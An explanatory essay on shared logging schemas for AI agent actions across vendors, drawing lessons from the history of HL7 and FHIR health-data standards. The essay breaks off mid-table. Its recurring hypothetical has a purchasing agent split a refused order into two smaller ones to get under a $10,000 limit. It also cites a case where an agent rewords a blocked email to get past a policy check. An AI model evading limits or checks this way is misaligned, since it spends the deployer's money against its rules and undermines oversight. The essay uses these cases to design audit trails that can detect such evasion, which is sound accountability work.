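# Designing shared logging schemas for AI agent actions across vendors

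## Why several organizations need to read the same agent logs

A shared logging schema for AI agents is an agreed list of the fields that a record of an agent's actions should contain. It specifies each field's format and meaning, and whether the field is required. Companies now assemble agents from parts supplied by different firms and use them on systems that belong to still other firms. Each firm keeps records in its own format. Anyone who later wants to know what an agent did, and who allowed it, has to collect and combine these records, which a common schema is meant to make possible.

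An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step toward its task, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. A language model does the planning, while a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The model and harness often run on different companies' machines, so the records of even a single agent's actions can be split between two companies.

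An action log records what an agent did, what it attempted and which of its requests other systems refused. A vendor supplies the model, the agent software or the logging product. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work and is responsible for its use. An auditor is anyone outside the team running the agent who examines its records, whether a regulator, a hired reviewer or an incident investigator.

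### An order in two halves

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a purchasing agent on one vendor's model and software. The agent tries to order 500 units at $30 each, for a total of $15,000, but the retailer's ordering system rejects the order because it exceeds a $10,000 limit. The agent then places two orders of 250 units, each totaling $7,500, and a manager approves each without seeing the other. The supplier's agent, which comes from a second vendor, accepts both orders. A payment service then makes two payments of $7,500, so the retailer spends the same $15,000 that its ordering system had rejected.

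Whether the agent did anything wrong depends partly on whether the limit applies to each order, in which case every step complied, or to the whole purchase, in which case the agent got around it. The agent's output might contain a plan to evade the limit, or it might show only that an error message had suggested smaller orders. To decide, an auditor needs the wording of the limit, the refused attempt, the agent's output between the refusal and the first small order, and whatever was on the manager's screen. The auditor also needs confirmation from outside the retailer that the supplier accepted both orders and the payment service paid for them.

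### One action as a record

Software engineers already have a format for such records. *Traces*, part of the documentation for the open-source software-monitoring project OpenTelemetry, describes a span as one unit of work with a start and an end. Spans that share a trace ID make up a trace. For an agent, a trace records a whole task, and each span records one timed step in it. Every span except the root also carries the ID of its parent, the step that gave rise to it, so a reader can rebuild the task as a tree.

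Here is the retailer's refused order as a span. The field names that begin with "gen_ai" and the rules for using them come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a list of agreed names for AI software. The values are invented and the identifiers are shortened.

| Field | Value | What it records | Status of the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trace_id | 7d20…e1 | The whole purchasing task | On every span |
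| span_id | 41ac…09 | This step | On every span |
| parent_id | b6f3…72 | The agent run that led to this step | Empty only on the root span |
| start_time, end_time | 09:14:02.110, 09:14:02.348 | When the step began and ended | On every span |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | The kind of step | Required |
| gen_ai.tool.name | place_order | The tool the agent used | Recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call_0193 | This particular use of the tool | Recommended if available |
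| error.type | order_limit_exceeded | The class of error | Required if the step ended in an error |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | quantity 500, unit price 30 | What the agent asked the tool to do | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | (none) | What the tool returned, if it succeeded | Opt-in |

The last column matters most to an auditor. An "opt-in" field is recorded only if somebody turns it on, and OpenTelemetry warns that both opt-in fields here may contain sensitive information. Under the default settings, the retailer's trace would show one failed call to place_order followed by two successful ones. It would omit the figure of 500 units, which is the only sign that the two later orders add up to the refused one.

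Even the error line depends on the ordering tool reporting a refusal as an error. If the tool instead returns an ordinary message stating the limit, the span's status stays at its default, Unset, which OpenTelemetry defines as successful completion without an error. The refused order would then look the same as the accepted ones.

The record also does not identify anyone who could be held accountable for the purchase. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for an agent's ID, name and version and for the provider of its model, all of which identify software. The fields listed there for creating an agent do not include one for its principal, the person or organization on whose authority it acts.

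### Who holds which part

Five organizations had a hand in the split order. In the example their logs contain the following.

| Organization | What its log contains | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor of the retailer's agent | The model's inputs and outputs, including any stated reason for splitting the order | The approvals, the supplier's acceptance, the payments |
| Retailer (deployer) | The refused attempt, the two orders and, in a separate system, the two approvals | The supplier's handling of the orders; the model's output, unless the retailer chose to store it |
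| Supplier (affected third party, and deployer of its own agent) | Two orders for 250 units and two acceptances | The refused attempt, the $10,000 limit, the approvals |
| Vendor of the supplier's agent | The inputs and outputs of the model that accepted the orders | Everything on the retailer's side |
| Payment service (tool operator) | Two payments of $7,500, with payer, payee and times | The quantities, the limit, any link between the payments |

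The supplier's position is the easiest to underrate. It received two ordinary orders from a known customer, and however carefully it checked its own log, it would not find a third order that never left the retailer. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a careful architecture for agents that work across organizations, but it leaves this gap in place. The receiving organization checks each incoming request and writes the allowed ones to its own signed log. The two organizations share only the public keys they use to verify each other's certificates. Each log entry gives the requesting agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments (a short fingerprint computed from them). An auditor can use the hash to check a copy of an order against the log, but someone else has to supply the copy.

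The payment service illustrates a different gap. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an agent system's monitoring may not cover the tools it uses. The retailer's trace can show that its agent requested a payment, but the payment service holds the proof that the money moved.

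The retailer comes closest to having a full record, but its log would be enough only if it had switched on the opt-in fields, stored the model's output, and linked the agent's trace to the approval system. That is a lot to expect even within one organization. The same guidance describes a payment approval that goes wrong somewhere among planning, retrieval and execution agents, where fragmented logs make it hard to explain the outcome or assign responsibility. The retailer's own controls are also in question, so an auditor who relies on its log alone has nothing to check it against.

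Auditors need different things from these records. An incident investigator wants the exact sequence of events across all five organizations, which requires synchronized clocks and identifiers that match across logs. The retailer's internal auditors focus on the control itself, so they need to know which version of the limit was in force and what information the manager had when approving. A hired reviewer who samples a year of purchases needs complete logs, because the two remaining orders look unremarkable if the refused attempt is missing. A regulator comparing many deployers needs a field such as "approved" to mean the same thing in every log. The supplier's auditors need only evidence that the retailer had authorized its agent to buy.

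### Debugging, security and accountability

Companies that log their agents have usually done so for other purposes, such as debugging, and chosen what to keep accordingly. A developer looking for a fault needs to know which step failed or ran slowly. Timings, error types and the tree of spans are enough for that, and a sample of traces will often do. OpenTelemetry marks certain fields as useful for sampling, which means deciding which traces to keep and which to drop. Sampling suits debugging because a fault that matters will generally recur, but the refused order happened only once, so a sample may not include it.

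Security teams look for intruders and misuse. ASD's ACSC advises operators to log changes to agents' identities and privileges, to capture the results of tool use in a form people can read, and to isolate agents so that they cannot write to the logs. In one of its scenarios, which resembles the split order, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive permissions, then modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The retailer's case involves no attacker. The credentials were valid and the permissions were in order, so a log designed for detecting intruders would show nothing suspicious.

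Logs used for accountability must link each action to the people and organizations behind it, including who authorized it, under what rule, and with whose approval. Outsiders must also be able to trust that nobody has altered the record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes building on the monitoring data that developers already collect by adding an explicit record of decisions, storage that accepts new entries but no edits, and views designed for auditors.

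*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a sample record for requests between agents and recommends it for incident response, compliance and debugging. The record contains the calling agent, the receiving agent, the permissions under which the request ran, the parent span, and an outcome of "completed", "failed" or "rejected". The separate value for rejections is better than a bare error because it would distinguish the retailer's refused order from a network fault. But the record has no field for the manager who approved an order or for the order's amount. One set of fields could probably be made rich enough for everyone. Agreeing on which traces to keep is harder, because the developer wants to discard most of them and the auditor cannot know in advance which ones will matter.

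Among its alternative views, *Auditable Agents* (2026) considers a more basic objection, that blocking a bad action at run time matters more than auditing it afterwards. The split order only partly supports this view, since the block worked but the $15,000 was spent anyway. A block that added up related orders would have caught the purchase, but the retailer would have little reason to build one until somebody had read the log and noticed the pattern. *Auditable Agents* also finds that earlier proposals cover only parts of what an audit needs. For example, signed delegation tokens, which prove what a user has allowed an agent to do, record the authorization but not the rest of the agent's run.

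### Who should keep the records coherent

An international scientific exchange on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, produced guidance on who is responsible for agent logging. Under this guidance, an agent is auditable if authorized parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Deployers should configure the logging for their own setting and protect it against tampering. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that assigns tasks to agents and passes work between them) should keep audit trails coherent across agents and organizations.

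This rule is workable inside the retailer, where it would oblige the team that runs the purchasing system to link the refused attempt, the two orders and the two approvals. It doesn't work between the retailer and the supplier, because each company's orchestration stops at the handoff of the order and nobody operates a layer above both. Reid and colleagues describe the same boundary in terms of governance. An organization that governs every agent in a system can act on the whole system, but it can't do so when several organizations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules.

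The parties could name a coordinator by contract, which may be simplest for a long-standing partnership but is less useful for a purchase between firms whose agents have never dealt with each other. Alternatively, each organization can write its records so that an organization it has never worked with can later combine them with other records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* takes this approach, with shared identifiers and event schemas that different actors can implement separately, within contractual and privacy limits. Its events concern the selection, fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring of models, so it would not by itself cover a purchase order, but the same approach applies. The organizations must agree on the fields beforehand, but they don't need a coordinator at the time of the action.

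Health care has been trying to agree on shared standards for records since the 1980s. A patient's record is spread across hospitals, laboratories and clinics that use software from competing vendors, and the person who needs to read it often works for none of the organizations that wrote it. *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* (Vreeman, 2025) reports that nearly everyone in the field agrees that good provenance (a record of where data came from) is necessary, yet organizations build their own versions internally because few have had a business reason to share one. Designers of agent logs should expect the same pattern. Vreeman is chief standards development officer at Health Level Seven International (HL7), which publishes the main standards for exchanging clinical data, and so has a stake in the view that common standards for AI provenance are inevitable. That makes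 the account of past indifference more persuasive, since it runs against that interest. Vreeman also notes that HL7 specifies how to make AI decisions traceable but leaves others to decide how to use the information, and a schema for agents would probably do the same. The comparison is weakest on motive, because a hospital seldom gains by hiding a blood test from the next doctor, whereas a deployer may have good reason to keep a refused order from an auditor.

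## What happened when hospitals tried to share one data format

In the 1970s many American hospitals ran billing and registration on a mainframe, while the laboratory, the pharmacy and the radiology department each bought a smaller computer from a different vendor. Nurses went from terminal to terminal to use them all. *The early history of health Level 7* (Spronk, 2026) puts the price of a custom link between two such systems at $100,000 to $500,000, and a link could take months to build.

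HL7 formed in 1987 to make links between hospital computer systems cheaper. Its version 2 standard specified a message format and left most other details open. In version 3, HL7 tried to settle those details in advance by deriving every message from one model of health care. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), its current standard, keeps much of that model but hides it from programmers. Anyone designing a schema for agent logs must also decide how much to specify and who has to do the work.

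### Version 2 and its blanks

The format began at the University of California at San Francisco. Donald Simborg, chief information officer of the university's medical center, had four computers from different manufacturers exchanging patient registrations by 1981. The network carried only about 400 broadcasts a day in its first year, but that was enough to show that it could not ensure every computer had received a broadcast. Simborg's team therefore switched to separate messages that each receiver had to acknowledge.

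Simborg later started a company to sell a similar network. By 1985 its board had concluded that the product would not succeed without a non-proprietary protocol, and agreed to put its own protocol into the public domain. The company organized the March 1987 meeting that led to HL7, and a first draft of the standard followed in October.

HL7 explicitly aimed for speed, and it avoided arguments over a data model by leaving the model implicit in the layout of its messages. A rival group called MEDIX, founded the same year, struggled to agree on a data model and never published a standard.

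A laboratory result from Spronk (2011), in *An explanation of HL7 version 3 in terms of HL7 version 2*, looks like this in version 2, slightly shortened and with an invented last line:

```
PID|||555-44-4444||EVERYWOMAN^EVE^E|JONES|19620320|F
OBX|1|NM|1554-5^GLUCOSE||182|mg/dl|70-105|H|||F
ZAN|ANALYZER-3|REPEAT
```

Each line is a segment, and vertical bars divide it into fields. The PID segment identifies the patient by number, name, mother's maiden name, date of birth and sex. The OBX segment reports a glucose level of 182 against a normal range of 70 to 105, with H for "high" and F for "final". The code 1554-5 comes from LOINC, a public catalog of codes for laboratory tests. A field's position alone determines its meaning, so a program that miscounts the bars will misread the result. The format does not put a name beside each value because the mainframe vendors wrote their software in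 COBOL, which, as Simborg recalled, could not handle such pairs.

Version 2 lets senders leave many fields blank, and a blank field appears as two bars with nothing between them. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (Tiwari, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve commonly used fields of the patient segment, of which only the identifier and the name are required. The header that opens every message must include the date, the message type and a control number. The names of the sending application and facility are optional, so a message can follow the standard without identifying its sender.

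HL7's *Control* (2019), the chapter of general rules for version 2.9, states that a receiver can infer nothing from a blank field, since the sender may or may not have had a value. The exception is when the two sides have adopted a profile, a published set of extra rules that narrows the standard for one use. This ambiguity is harmless for a mother's maiden name, but in an agent log it would make an order that nobody approved look the same as one whose approval the deployer had chosen not to export.

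The invented third line is a Z-segment, which the laboratory uses to record which machine ran the test and that the test was a repeat. HL7 reserves every segment code beginning with Z for local use and promises never to define one itself. This rule was already in version 2.1, published in 1990. Z-segments let a hospital send whatever its departments needed without waiting for a committee, but a receiver who has never dealt with this laboratory cannot look up what the line means.

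Even the standard parts of a message can need a private agreement between sender and receiver. Version 2 offers two ways to update a list. In HL7's example of the first, a hospital sends a patient's next of kin, and each new list replaces the old one, so leaving out a sister deletes her entry. In its example of the second, every allergy carries a code for "add" or "delete", so an allergy that the sender leaves out stays on file. Where a list could be updated either way, the sender and receiver have to agree on which method to use.

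HL7 acknowledged in its *Introduction* to version 2.7 that the standard cannot be true "plug and play" because hospitals' processes and data differ too much. It expected most sites to need negotiated agreements, with the standard as a template. In *The Rise and Fall of HL7* (2011), Eliot Muir called the phrase "HL7 compliant" meaningless, since the most a vendor can do is send messages whose fields map adequately onto its own database. Muir's company sells software for connecting incompatible health systems, so his remark is partly a sales pitch, but developers inside HL7 reported much the same. Grahame Grieve, who co-chaired one of HL7's version 3 committees, wrote in Health Intersections' *HL7 standards V2 vs V3* (2011) that implementers ignored many fields in the core segments and misused most of the rest. Several Australian vendors were spending "inordinate amounts of time" adjusting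 messages so that one system could read another's.

Yet version 2 spread further than anything that came after it. In the early 1990s, HL7's marketing promised interfaces for about $10,000 instead of $100,000. The large vendors thought HL7 wildly exaggerated how easy version 2 was, although they were also losing interface revenue to it. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, a systematic review, reports that 95% of US healthcare organizations use it. Replying to Muir, Grieve argued that version 2 did well because it defined meanings loosely, and that it did not scale for the same reason.

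A loose schema for agent logs would probably spread in the same way, but its readers would be worse off than the hospitals. A hospital and a laboratory negotiate a connection once and then use it for years. Someone investigating the retailer's split order would see five organizations' logs for the first time after the money was gone, and some of those organizations might not want to explain their local fields.

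### Version 3 and the model behind it

In the mid-1990s, HL7 set out to fix the inconsistency at its source. Version 3 starts from the Reference Information Model (RIM), an abstract description of the things and events in health care and the relations between them. The RIM descends from the data modeling on which MEDIX had stalled. In Spronk's explanation, which uses version 2 terms, designers define one generic observation and derive the laboratory result, the free-text note and the allergy from it. They then derive a special form of the laboratory result for microbiology.

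Designers take several such steps to produce a message. They start with the RIM and derive a model for one domain, such as laboratories, then a refined model for a particular exchange, then a description of the message's hierarchy. The last step yields a schema in XML, a text format that labels each value by name. At every level they start from what the level above permits and rule out what they don't need, which Grieve calls "design by constraint".

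The method fixed defects in version 2, where a coded value has three main parts (the code, its description and the coding system) and a sender may omit any of them. The entry "^Glucose" is valid in version 2, although it has no code and no coding system. Version 3 requires both. It can also express relations that version 2 cannot, for example that a patient had emergency surgery because an ultrasound scan had shown a ruptured lung. The retailer's two small orders matter because they followed a refusal, so an agent log needs to record relations of this sort too.

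Version 3 was bulkier and harder to use. Spronk's glucose result takes two lines in version 2 and 38 lines of XML in version 3. Jeff Brandt, commenting on Muir's post, counted 1,530 bytes in a version 3 section stating that a patient had no allergies.

In 2011 HL7 convened a "Fresh Look" task force to ask what HL7 would design if it started again. Grieve responded with a Health Intersections post, *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011). He granted that version 3 worked for anyone with enough skill and money, and that it was the best choice for some purposes. But he argued that it had failed as a general solution for everybody and could not take HL7 any further.

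Several of Grieve's seven reasons concern cost. HL7 had to do all the possible modeling up front because the cost of changing a model later was too frightening. The resulting models were too big to implement without a large program and highly skilled insiders. Design by constraint added to the difficulty, and the decision to favor no particular technology made implementation more expensive.

Grieve also doubted that version 3 had addressed the right problem, since it imposed consistency on HL7's standards when most of the inconsistency came from elsewhere. The RIM had produced "semantic interoperability but not clinical interoperability", and people discovered the difference only by trying it. Roughly, two systems could interpret a record the same way and still not exchange what clinicians needed. He thought HL7 had tried to please too many kinds of implementer and had pleased none of them.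 It also hadn't found a convincing way to specify what systems should do when they exchange data, as opposed to what the data should look like.

Grieve compared version 3 to a sandbox with high walls. It worked well for those who adopted all of it, but most organizations implement a general standard because somebody else chose it. Vendors of agent software will also be implementing somebody else's choice if a logging schema is designed mainly for auditors.

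A companion post, Health Intersections' *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011), argued the opposite. Other standards bodies had joined the modeling effort but left when they saw how hard it was, while HL7 finished it. Several countries were starting national health programs that needed more than version 2 could reasonably provide, and they made version 3 work. The effort also produced a closely examined model, detailed descriptions of clinical information and many requirements drawn from real use. Grieve wrote that nobody would have cared enough to set up a task force if version 3 had not succeeded.

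Most of the replies that Grieve summarized in Health Intersections' *v3 has failed* (2011) defended HL7. Some readers said version 3 had not failed, citing the national programs, record systems built directly on the RIM, and version 3's document standard. Others thought it had attempted something impossibly hard. Grieve had believed that too, but now thought version 3 made a hard task harder. Several people wanted HL7 to invest in better software tools. Grieve called this "doubling down", because tools could help people cope with a difficult standard but would not make it simpler. No one really disputed the narrower claim that version 3, as it stood, was not a way forward for HL7, and Grieve judged that the case for failure had narrowly won.

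Grieve was not neutral, since he had drafted a replacement only days before. But the two cases are compatible, because the model was useful even though most people who had to write software did not want to work with it directly. Later experience fits both. Tiwari and colleagues find that version 3 messaging saw limited adoption because it was complex, while version 3's document standard became widely used. They also credit the RIM with making the representation of clinical relationships more consistent.

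### A document that people could still read

HL7 released the successful document standard, the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), in 2000. A CDA document has a header with structured data about the document and a body with the clinical content. The body combines readable text with coded entries that software can process. Unlike a message, which software processes on arrival, a CDA document is a complete record that an organization keeps and a clinician can authenticate. Hospitals use CDA for documents such as discharge summaries and referrals.

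Tiwari and colleagues attribute much of CDA's adoption to its readable text. A clinic whose software could not process the coded entries could still display the document to a doctor, so organizations could start exchanging documents before mastering the full standard. Grieve thought that CDA had succeeded almost in spite of the parts it took from version 3, and reported that countless people would have preferred version 2 segments inside a web-like page. Because the format was flexible, institutions differed in how carefully they wrote the documents and how much they coded.

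A possible lesson from CDA is that agent logs should store what people saw alongside the coded fields. An auditor can learn more from the text on a manager's approval screen than from a field with the value "approved". The text and the field can also conflict, so a schema that includes both would need a rule for which one takes precedence.

### FHIR as a proposal and as a standard

Grieve's replacement was a draft called "Resources for Health". Grieve modeled the draft on the web interface of Highrise, a commercial product that people had recommended as simple to implement (Grieve, 2011, *Letter to RFH Readers*). It covered enough to exchange laboratory reports. Grieve had written all of it by hand, and offered to give it to HL7 if HL7 wanted to develop it further.

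The draft kept much of version 3. Grieve mapped every part of it to the RIM and based most parts on components that version 3 had already defined, with simpler data types. Health Intersections' *Resources For Health* (2011) describes the change as moving the complexity out of the format that implementers handle and into the definitions behind it. Programmers would benefit from the rigor "without even seeing it", according to the letter, and design by constraint would stay in the layer where the modelers worked. The post's test of success was whether a programmer or a hospital executive could look at the specification for a few minutes and be ready to build something.

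The draft became FHIR. Its building block is the resource, a small record of one kind of thing, such as a patient, an observation or a request for a test. Here is the glucose result as an Observation resource, adapted from *HL7 Message examples* (Spronk, 2025). Short names replace the web addresses that FHIR uses to identify code systems and extensions. The extension is invented to match the Z-segment above.

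```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "extension": [
    { "url": "GHH-Lab/repeat-test", "valueBoolean": true }
  ],
  "status": "final",
  "code": {
    "coding": [ { "system": "LOINC", "code": "1554-5" } ]
  },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/555-44-4444" },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2023-02-15T07:30:00-04:00",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 182, "unit": "mg/dL" },
  "interpretation": [ { "coding": [ { "code": "H" } ] } ],
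  "referenceRange": [
    { "low": { "value": 70 }, "high": { "value": 105 } }
  ]
}
```

Every value now has a name beside it. The "subject" line points to a separate Patient resource that holds the patient's details, so many observations can refer to one patient without repeating the name and date of birth. Designers combine ready-made pieces like these into larger records, whereas in version 3 they would have derived each message from a general model.

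Software usually reads and writes resources through a web interface. HL7 compares a FHIR server to a room of filing cabinets, with one cabinet for each type of form. A program can request one patient's observations whenever it needs them, whereas under version 2 it typically had to wait for another system to send a message. Systems can also exchange resources inside messages and documents, although Spronk notes that most servers support only the web interface.

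The most important rule determines what goes into a resource. *FHIR from 1,000 Feet*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, describes it as an 80/20 rule, under which a data element typically gets in only if 80% of the relevant systems will use it. Everything else goes into extensions. The mother's maiden name, which had its own position in version 2, is an extension in FHIR, and so is the laboratory's note about the repeated test. The note's "url" line identifies the extension and, in a real resource, would link to a published definition, which the Z-segment did not do.

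HL7 insists that there can be no stigma in using extensions, because they keep FHIR's core simple. It also advises applications not to reject a resource merely because it contains extensions. Both rules rest on what HL7 calls the most fundamental principle in FHIR, that ease of implementation comes first in every design decision.

A record can follow the shared format and still be wrong. Spronk's own FHIR version of the glucose result is flagged N, for "normal", although the value is 182 and the range ends at 105. The version 2 original correctly has H, for "high". The error was evidently made in translation, and a format check would not catch it because N is a valid code. In the same way, a refused order could pass through three vendors' software and arrive as "completed".

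Grieve's letter left open whether HL7 could govern the process well enough to reach the right number of resources, each specific enough to use and general enough to reuse. The first trial standard had 49 resources, according to *Musculoskeletal Disorder (MSD) Health Data Collection, Personalized Management and Exchange*, and Release 5 has 157, according to NIH's *Key FHIR Resources*. Tiwari and colleagues report that official certification of electronic health record (EHR) systems, the software in which hospitals and clinics keep patient data, did not guarantee that the systems could exchange data in practice.

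### How far the comparison goes

Someone has to reconcile the differences between hospital systems. With HL7 version 2, this work was done separately for each pair of systems, and with version 3, much of it fell to implementers. With FHIR, the designers of the standard do more of it, and they do it once. The designers of an agent log could likewise keep a careful model of principals, permissions and actions in the background and give developers a short list of named fields.

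The history also supports starting small. Clement McDonald, who led an early standard for clinical data, limited it to laboratory results because that was where the data was. Colleagues objected that even this was impossibly large, or that a standard was not worth making unless it covered all medical communication. McDonald's group published it in 1988, and HL7 later based its own format for laboratory results on it. A shared schema for agents might similarly start with tool calls that spend money or change records.

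Version 2 of HL7 also defines trigger events, such as a patient's admission, that create the need for a message. This feature is worth copying because a list of fields does not specify when to write a record. A schema for agents could name refusals and approvals as events that always produce a record.

The comparison with hospitals starts to weaken when it comes to the pace of change. The American National Standards Institute approved eight releases of version 2 between February 1996 and February 2011, about one every two years, which was tolerable because a glucose test changes little in that time. Agent software changes within months, and developers are still inventing new kinds of action for it to take, so a committee that meets three times a year would always be describing outdated agents. But a schema that changed with every product would make old logs unreadable, and one that never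 dropped anything would repeat the history of version 2. Every release of version 2 had to remain compatible with earlier ones, which is why Grieve called it "a hostage to past mistakes". Designers of agent logs will probably need a very stable core and a quick way to add extensions.

Agent logs also differ from hospital messages in volume. The San Francisco hospital had 550 beds and produced about 400 broadcasts a day. Hospitals now send far more, but a clinical message still tends to record an event such as an admission or a test result, whereas a span records one step of an agent's work. If the retailer's agent took 40 steps for each purchase and made 1,000 purchases a day, it would write 40,000 spans daily, many of which could contain long passages of model input and output. A hospital can keep every laboratory result, so HL7's message standards could largely leave it to others to decide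 what to keep, but a logging schema has to specify this.

The most serious difference is who writes the record and who is waiting for it. A laboratory reports a fact about a patient to a doctor who asked for it, and if the result does not arrive, the doctor calls. Nobody outside the retailer is waiting for the record of the refused order, so nobody will notice if it is missing. Some medical records are closer to agent logs. A chart can become evidence against the clinician who wrote it, and EHR systems keep audit logs of what their users do. But HL7 mostly designed for senders who want the receiver to understand, which is largely why the flexibility in its designs is safe. A deployer under investigation could use the same flexibility to leave an optional field blank, or to put an awkward detail in a private extension that the auditor's software accepts and ignores.

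FHIR's 80% rule would also produce a poor core schema for agent logs. The rule works in medicine because most clinical systems already record what most clinicians need. Agent logs mostly serve debugging, so a core based on existing practice would leave the manager's approval and the version of the spending limit to extensions. The core for agent logs has to be based on what an auditor needs to know, even if few products record it yet.

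## Deriving the fields from the questions auditors ask

A designer can derive the schema's fields by first listing the questions auditors will ask and the rules they will check, then listing the fields needed for each. The schema combines these lists, including each field only once even if several rules need it. Any field that isn't on the lists needs some other justification.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) derives its schema roughly this way from three kinds of incident. In one, a coding agent deletes a company's live database, and investigators must find out which command ran, which automatic check evaluated it and whether a person approved it. The schema has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command as executed, its effects, and where the agent's information, code and delegated task each came from. None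 of the three incidents depended on what kind of data the agent sent out, and the schema has no field for that.

A field can also be on the list but missing from the code. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) breaks the goal of accountability into tasks, including logging tool calls with their parameters. Its short code sample for logging before an action stores the time, session, action name and phase, but no parameters. The sample is only an illustration, but it suggests that the procedure should end with somebody checking the finished record against the list.

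The questions have to be exact. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a test that accountants apply before they accept an assurance engagement. Before anyone reads a log, the parties specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a decision. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test. The retailer's $10,000 limit also fails until someone decides whether it applies to each order or to the whole purchase.

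Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. But as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the logging provisions prescribe no particular fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory.

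### What a verdict has to contain

*Auditable Agents* derives its requirements from the verdict an audit should produce, which it writes as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under audit is s, its context is c, the finding of "comply" or "violate" is ν, the component or chain of components responsible is r, and whatever protects the record from alteration is σ. Each part depends on a different property of the system. The framework calls these properties dimensions and pairs each with two measures.

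| Part | Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; how much of the run lies in the missing phases |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
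| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of the recovered chain |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of the protection against changes; time needed to verify it |

In the split order, seven steps on the retailer's side matter to an auditor: the refused attempt, two orders, two approvals and two payment requests. A log of the agent's successful tool calls contains four of them, so it covers 4/7 of the relevant actions. The framework measures fields separately from actions because a log could cover all seven and still be useless if it left out the quantities. If the log identifies the agent but nobody behind it, the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility is zero.

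Context is easy to neglect because every recorded action can be accurate without it. In an example from *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewords it and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a successful attempt to get around the check, and the retailer's auditor would have the same trouble.

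*Auditable Agents* settles on five dimensions because each can fail while the others hold, and it argues that other candidates either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how a designer may collect evidence. It offers no formal proof that the list is complete, and the list depends on the form of the verdict. For example, V does not include the reason an agent acted as it did. Under the framework, a run counts as auditable when seven of the ten measures reach thresholds chosen for the deployment, but there is no guidance on choosing them, so a deployer that sets its own could pass almost any log.

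### Why one missing field is enough

For policy checkability, the framework covers only structural rules, meaning those a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a rule against a log returns comply, violate or undecidable. The result is undecidable when the log lacks the fields needed to tell whether the agent followed the rule.

Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents* concerns this last outcome. In slightly simplified notation, let π be a rule and L the log. F(π) is the set of fields that the rule requires, and S(π) is the set of steps in the run that could supply them, which must contain at least one step. R(s, L) is the set of fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log. The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable". Then:

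> If some field in F(π) is missing from R(s, L) for every step s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

The published proof nearly restates the claim, because it counts a rule as decidable only if the log contains every required field. Zhao gives a better reason. Suppose a rule requires a manager to approve every order, and the log has no field for approvals. In one possible history the manager approved both small orders, and in another nobody did. The log is identical in both, so a program that reads only the log must return the same answer for both. "Comply" and "violate" would each be wrong for one of the histories, so the answer must be "undecidable". The two histories would still look the same if the retailer recorded 400,000 spans a day instead of 40,000, as long as no span recorded an approval.

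The proposition is a little too strong, because a rule may not need all its fields in every case. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) worked on the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They treated each fact in a hospital's log as true, false or unknown. If a rule requires two things and one of them is false, the rule is broken even if the other is unknown. Suppose the retailer had a single rule that every order must have an approval and a matching payment. A payment of $8,000 for a $7,500 order would break it even if the log did not record approvals. Other facts can stand in for a missing field. If the ordering system cannot place an order without an approval, a successful order is evidence of one. So "required" has to mean that the rest of the log cannot settle whether the rule was followed.

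An undecidable result is still useful if it comes with an explanation. The method of Garg and colleagues returns the part of the policy that remains to be checked, so the auditor knows what to ask for next. Zhao describes a hypothetical case where a firm's policy requires a recorded permission for each external email, but the server that issues permissions has lost an hour of its log. Reporting a violation would be an error, since the permission may have existed. The lost log should be reported as a separate record-keeping finding because of the deployer's incentives: one that has broken a rule would much prefer a result of "undecidable" to "violate".

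### Six rules for the split order

Suppose the retailer has six rules for its purchasing agent:

- A manager approves every order.
- The agent may not resubmit a refused order in parts.
- The agent stays within its delegated authority.
- Each payment equals its order.
- No customer data goes to suppliers.
- Every order traces to a named employee.

The base schema records the time, agent, tool, arguments and result of each successful call. The table adds to this schema one step at a time. The table's last column shows the framework's measure of policy checkability, which is the number of decidable rules divided by the total number of rules.

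| Schema | What the addition must contain | Rules that become decidable | Decidable in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
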